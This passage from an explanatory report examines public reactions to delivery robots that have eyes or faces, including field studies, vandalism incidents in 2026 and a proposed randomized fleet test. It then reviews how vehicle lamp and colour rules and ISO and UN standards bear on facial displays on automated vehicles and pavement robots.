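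Another field observation, *Robots Among Us*, concluded that the eye contact and body language people use with one another are useless with robots, which leaves people unsure how a robot will move next. This is hard to reconcile with Streeter's comparison of the robot's eyes to eye contact. But the conclusion is about cues between people, so it doesn't rule out people learning to read robotic eyes that reliably match the robot's plans.

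In Pittsburgh, Weinberg and colleagues found that many people didn't know what the robots were for, and that residents with little information made up stories about their purpose and how they worked. Robots distracted children and dogs and got in people's way, and some passers-by helped stuck robots. Conditions were favourable, since many routes used wide or quiet pavements and the robots didn't run in heavy rain or snow. The robots were usually empty. Residents placed only nine orders with the participating businesses, and Kiwibot simulated about 1,400 deliveries so that people would meet the robots more often.

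People's willingness to help stuck robots is perhaps the best evidence that they respond to them socially. Observers in Estonia saw people help robots stuck in heavy snow, and people there often called the robots cute on social media. Some commenters objected that passers-by were giving delivery companies free labour. But this help doesn't show that people read a robot's face as a signal, since they can tell it is stuck from its spinning wheels.

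In a campus experiment for *Facial Features Integration in Last Mile Delivery Robots* (2024), researchers at Johannes Kepler University in Austria sent a robot along a busy path at lunchtime with no expression, a happy face or an angry one. They recorded a passer-by's smile as a positive reaction and visible discomfort as a negative one. They also noted who made eye contact with the robot, stopped, or experimented with it, for example by blocking its path, talking to it or taking a picture.

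These categories are good for measuring whether people like a robot, but of little use for measuring whether people understand it. Somebody who stops might be letting the robot pass, wondering where it will go, or getting ready to photograph it. To measure understanding, the researchers would have had to ask people which way the robot was about to go, or count how often people stepped into its path when it showed each face.

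Most researchers can't experiment on a commercial fleet, for example by switching off the eyes on half of the robots to see what changes. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) notes that commercial robots increasingly operate in public outside researchers' control, and that recent field studies have mainly relied on observation.

### Affection and vandalism in 2026

Public reactions to delivery robots have varied widely, and some people have tried to destroy them. Students in Berkeley held a candlelight vigil for a Kiwibot that caught fire, according to a Bold Italic article about the writer's urge to kick the robots. Cities Today reports that most residents who spoke to San José's transport department were open to having the robots on the pavement, although some worried about jobs and surveillance. It also reports that the city found no clear benefit for the community or local businesses.

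By 2026 far more people were encountering delivery robots. Ohio State University uses 125 Avride robots, which made nearly 235,000 deliveries in the 2025–26 academic year, according to Axios' *A new class of delivery bots heads to campus* (2026). Egitto (2026) reported in *Arlington's new delivery robots prompt mix of curiosity, annoyance from locals* that Avride's robots mostly drew curious glances and photographs when they started delivering in Arlington, Virginia, in June 2026, while online comments were mixed.

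Elsewhere, people attacked delivery robots. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn't get smashed first* (2026) describes a crowd in Los Angeles that surrounded and beat a robot, a man in Miami who tried to throw one off a bridge, and three men in Sacramento who filmed themselves knocking one over and slamming it on the pavement. Their video, captioned "Protecting the world from AI," had nearly 2.5 million views. When a bystander in Los Angeles tried to stop a man from kicking a robot, the man crouched, looked straight into its LED eyes, told it "You suck" and kicked it again.

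The eyes didn't protect that robot. They may have given the man something to address, but one attack isn't enough to tell whether eyes provoke people or usually restrain them. The caption from Sacramento suggests that some attackers object to AI in general, and a friendlier expression would do little to change their minds.

Robots began delivering for Uber Eats in Philadelphia in March 2026. Byrne (2026) reports in *Why a pink potato-like robot is wheeling around Philadelphia* that Philip Dames, an engineer at Temple University, saw "the whole spectrum" of reactions. Most people barely looked at the robots, but someone kicked one over and someone else sat on one and wrote "DESTROY ME PLZ" on it. The artist Madison Polidoro built a friendlier robot in response, with blond hair, blue eyes and a tongue hanging out. When a delivery robot met Polidoro's on a pavement, the delivery robot steered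 around it.

Some complaints are about robots blocking the way rather than about their expressions. In Chicago, a runner filmed a cluster of Coco robots blocking a pavement. The company apologized and said a deployment error had made several robots change route at once as they left their station, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). Even if the robots had displayed their intentions perfectly, the runner would still have had to go round them, and a wheelchair user on a narrow pavement might not have been able to get past.

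News reports can't show how common attacks are, because they leave out the thousands of uneventful deliveries. Companies could test whether a face helps by switching off the eyes on half of their robots, chosen at random. Robot.com's chief executive told Wessling and Demaitre that its robots had worked a quarter of a million revenue-earning hours in the first half of 2026. If people attacked robots without eyes once every 1,000 hours (an invented rate), that half of the fleet would suffer about 125 attacks over a similar six months. If eyes prevented 30% of attacks, the other half would suffer about 88, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The robots' cameras could also show whether fewer people stepped the wrong way when the eyes pointed where the robot was going.

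### Lamp rules

No rule in the review specifically covers artificial eyes or smiles. Older rules about lamps affect them most. In the United States and Canada, the lighting standards FMVSS 108 and CMVSS 108 restrict the colour, position, brightness and activation pattern of a vehicle's exterior lamps. A smile that lights up on the grille when the car is about to stop would have to meet all of these restrictions, as would eyes on a screen, whose lit area changes as the pupils move.

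A painted, motorized eyeball like the Tokyo cart's, the best technical solution to the Mona Lisa effect, may be legally easier to fit for daytime use because it gives off no light. At night it would need a lamp to be visible, and that lamp would come under the same rules.

Colour rules are a particular problem for faces that use colour to convey meaning. SAE J578, an industry standard, defines the permitted shades of automotive signal colours, and the American manual on road signs and markings sets conventions that new vehicle signals must not be confused with. It is doubtful that the green happy face and red sad face that Chang tested would comply with either. People understood symbols such as a green walking figure better than faces, but an uncoloured smile is less likely to resemble a traffic sign.

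United Nations Regulation 149 governs projections onto the road and allows only white symbols. According to Tran and colleagues, it does not specify their shape. The color rule would prohibit a projected green smile but would not by itself prohibit a white one.

### Standards for automated vehicles

Rules written specifically for automated vehicles deal mostly with showing that the vehicle is driving itself. SAE J3134, a 2019 recommended practice, covers marker lamps for this purpose. China had a similar national standard in draft at the time of Tran and colleagues' review. Singapore requires automated vehicles to display distinctive lighting in automated mode, and was the only country in the review with an enacted legal instrument aimed at such vehicles.

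None of these gives a meaning to a glance or a smile. A manufacturer could fit both the marker lamp and a face, but the two might interfere. The face in Nottingham used blue-green LEDs, close to Mercedes-Benz's turquoise. If pedestrians learn that turquoise means "driving itself", they would have to work out when a turquoise smile also signals what the car intends to do.

Two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) deal with external communication more broadly. ISO/TR 23049, a technical report from 2018, covers the ergonomics of visual communication from automated vehicles to other road users. ISO/PAS 23735, published in 2025, gives further ergonomic guidance. Neither is a law, so neither would by itself stop a company from fitting eyes. But guidance of this kind favours messages about the vehicle over instructions to pedestrians, and eyes and smiles fit that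 preference better than the word WALK does. They fit less well with the other common recommendation, that messages be easy to understand, because people disagree about whether a smile means that the car will stop.

A planned ISO report on how to evaluate road users' behaviour, registered in 2021 as project 23720, could affect how faces on vehicles are judged. If its method lets researchers explain a display beforehand, a smile could do well, as it did in Rouchitsas and Alm's second experiment. If participants have to interpret the display unaided, a smile would probably do worse, as it did in their first. A method that counts only ratings of friendliness or trust would favour faces whether or not they improved people's decisions.

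A separate series of standards for pavement robots, ISO 4448, was still in draft at the time of the review. It could specify what a robot's eyes should do when it yields or turns, so that people wouldn't have to learn a new code for each company. American officials have often regulated these robots above the local level, and Weinberg and colleagues note that Pennsylvania law defines them as "pedestrians". Rules for car lamps have little bearing on a machine with that status, which may be one reason faces appeared on pavements first. The robots' low speed and the value of a likeable brand are probably at least as important.

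The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe develops vehicle regulations that many countries share. It has had a working party on automated vehicles (GRVA) since 2018, and a task force on signalling requirements for these vehicles, under its lighting group (GRE), received its mandate in 2019. Tran and colleagues list the working party and the task force as forums where countries coordinate technical requirements, but they cite no binding UN rule from either on awareness or intent signals. Without one, a manufacturer that wanted to sell a car with moving eyes worldwide would probably have to persuade regulators market by market.

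Tran and colleagues propose that regulators agree on a small set of basic signals for every automated vehicle and let companies add others for particular places, such as shared spaces. They compare this with turn signals, where rules fix the colour and flashing rate but manufacturers choose the styling. A face could be one of the additions, but a standard for eyes would have to define what each direction of gaze means before it set their size or colour, because when the eyes turn away from a pedestrian, they already mean opposite things on the Tokyo cart and Serve's robot.
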